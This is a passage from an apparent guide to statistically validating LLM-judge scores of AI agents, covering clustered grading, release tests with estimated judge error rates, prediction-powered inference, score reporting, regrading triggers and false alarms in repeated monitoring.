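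Grading more criteria per task adds less to the sample than it seems to. Grading ten criteria on each of 30 tasks produces 300 verdicts, but one misread file can affect all ten verdicts on a task. A cautious developer therefore treats these as 30 observations and compares the human and judge scores for each whole task. This comparison also works for gates and all-or-nothing scores, as long as people grade every criterion on the sampled tasks. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the standard method cannot directly combine labels on single items with a score calculated for a group, and adapts the method for search rankings.

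Release decisions need an extra margin. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit when the judge's error rates are estimates. Suppose the limit is 10% and the judge is right on 90% of failures and 90% of successes. For an agent exactly at the limit, the judge would flag 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%, of the outputs. With 1,000 judge verdicts and exactly known error rates, an agent would pass the test if the judge flagged fewer than about 16%. If the error rates come from 100 human grades, ten of them failures, the threshold falls to about 12.7%. Only an agent with a true failure rate of about 3% or less would usually pass, so the developer might withhold one that meets the limit. Feng and colleagues found that versions of prediction-powered inference were better at approving acceptable models, although their own method shows more clearly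 which of the judge's errors make approval difficult.

### Reporting the score

A reader needs to know whether a score is raw or corrected. Arawjo's reporting checklist includes the judge's exact model version, prompt and settings. It also covers how the researchers chose outputs for human grading, who graded them, how well the graders agreed, and how many human grades the combined data are equivalent to. Fiedler adds the judge's sensitivity and specificity, with confidence intervals, and whether the workers shared one set of error rates.

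For the worked example, a developer could write: "The estimated pass rate is 80% (95% interval 74% to 86%), from 1,100 judge verdicts and 100 randomly chosen human grades, using PPI++. The judge's raw pass rate was 74%." A comparison of workers should also give an interval for the difference between their pass rates. If the judge performs close to chance on one worker's output, Fiedler recommends weakening the claim instead of picking the correction that gives the most favourable result.

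### When to repeat the check

A new worker needs new human grades, because the judge may make different errors on its output. New grades are also needed after a major change to the worker's prompt or tools, when users start to ask for different things, and especially when a worker is trained against the judge.

A new judge usually takes less work to check, because the developer can run it on the saved outputs and compare its grades with the existing human ones, as long as the criteria have not changed. The same test works when a supplier updates the judge's model. But choosing the best of many judges on one set of outputs is a form of tuning, so it helps to set aside some graded outputs for a final test.

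Regular checks also create false alarms. If each weekly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, 20 independent checks have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Merad and colleagues use confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole series. In their simulations, each batch had 500 outputs, 50 of them with human grades. Their monitor averages all the batches so far, so it is slow to detect a decline after a long good period. Averaging only recent batches lets it detect the decline sooner.
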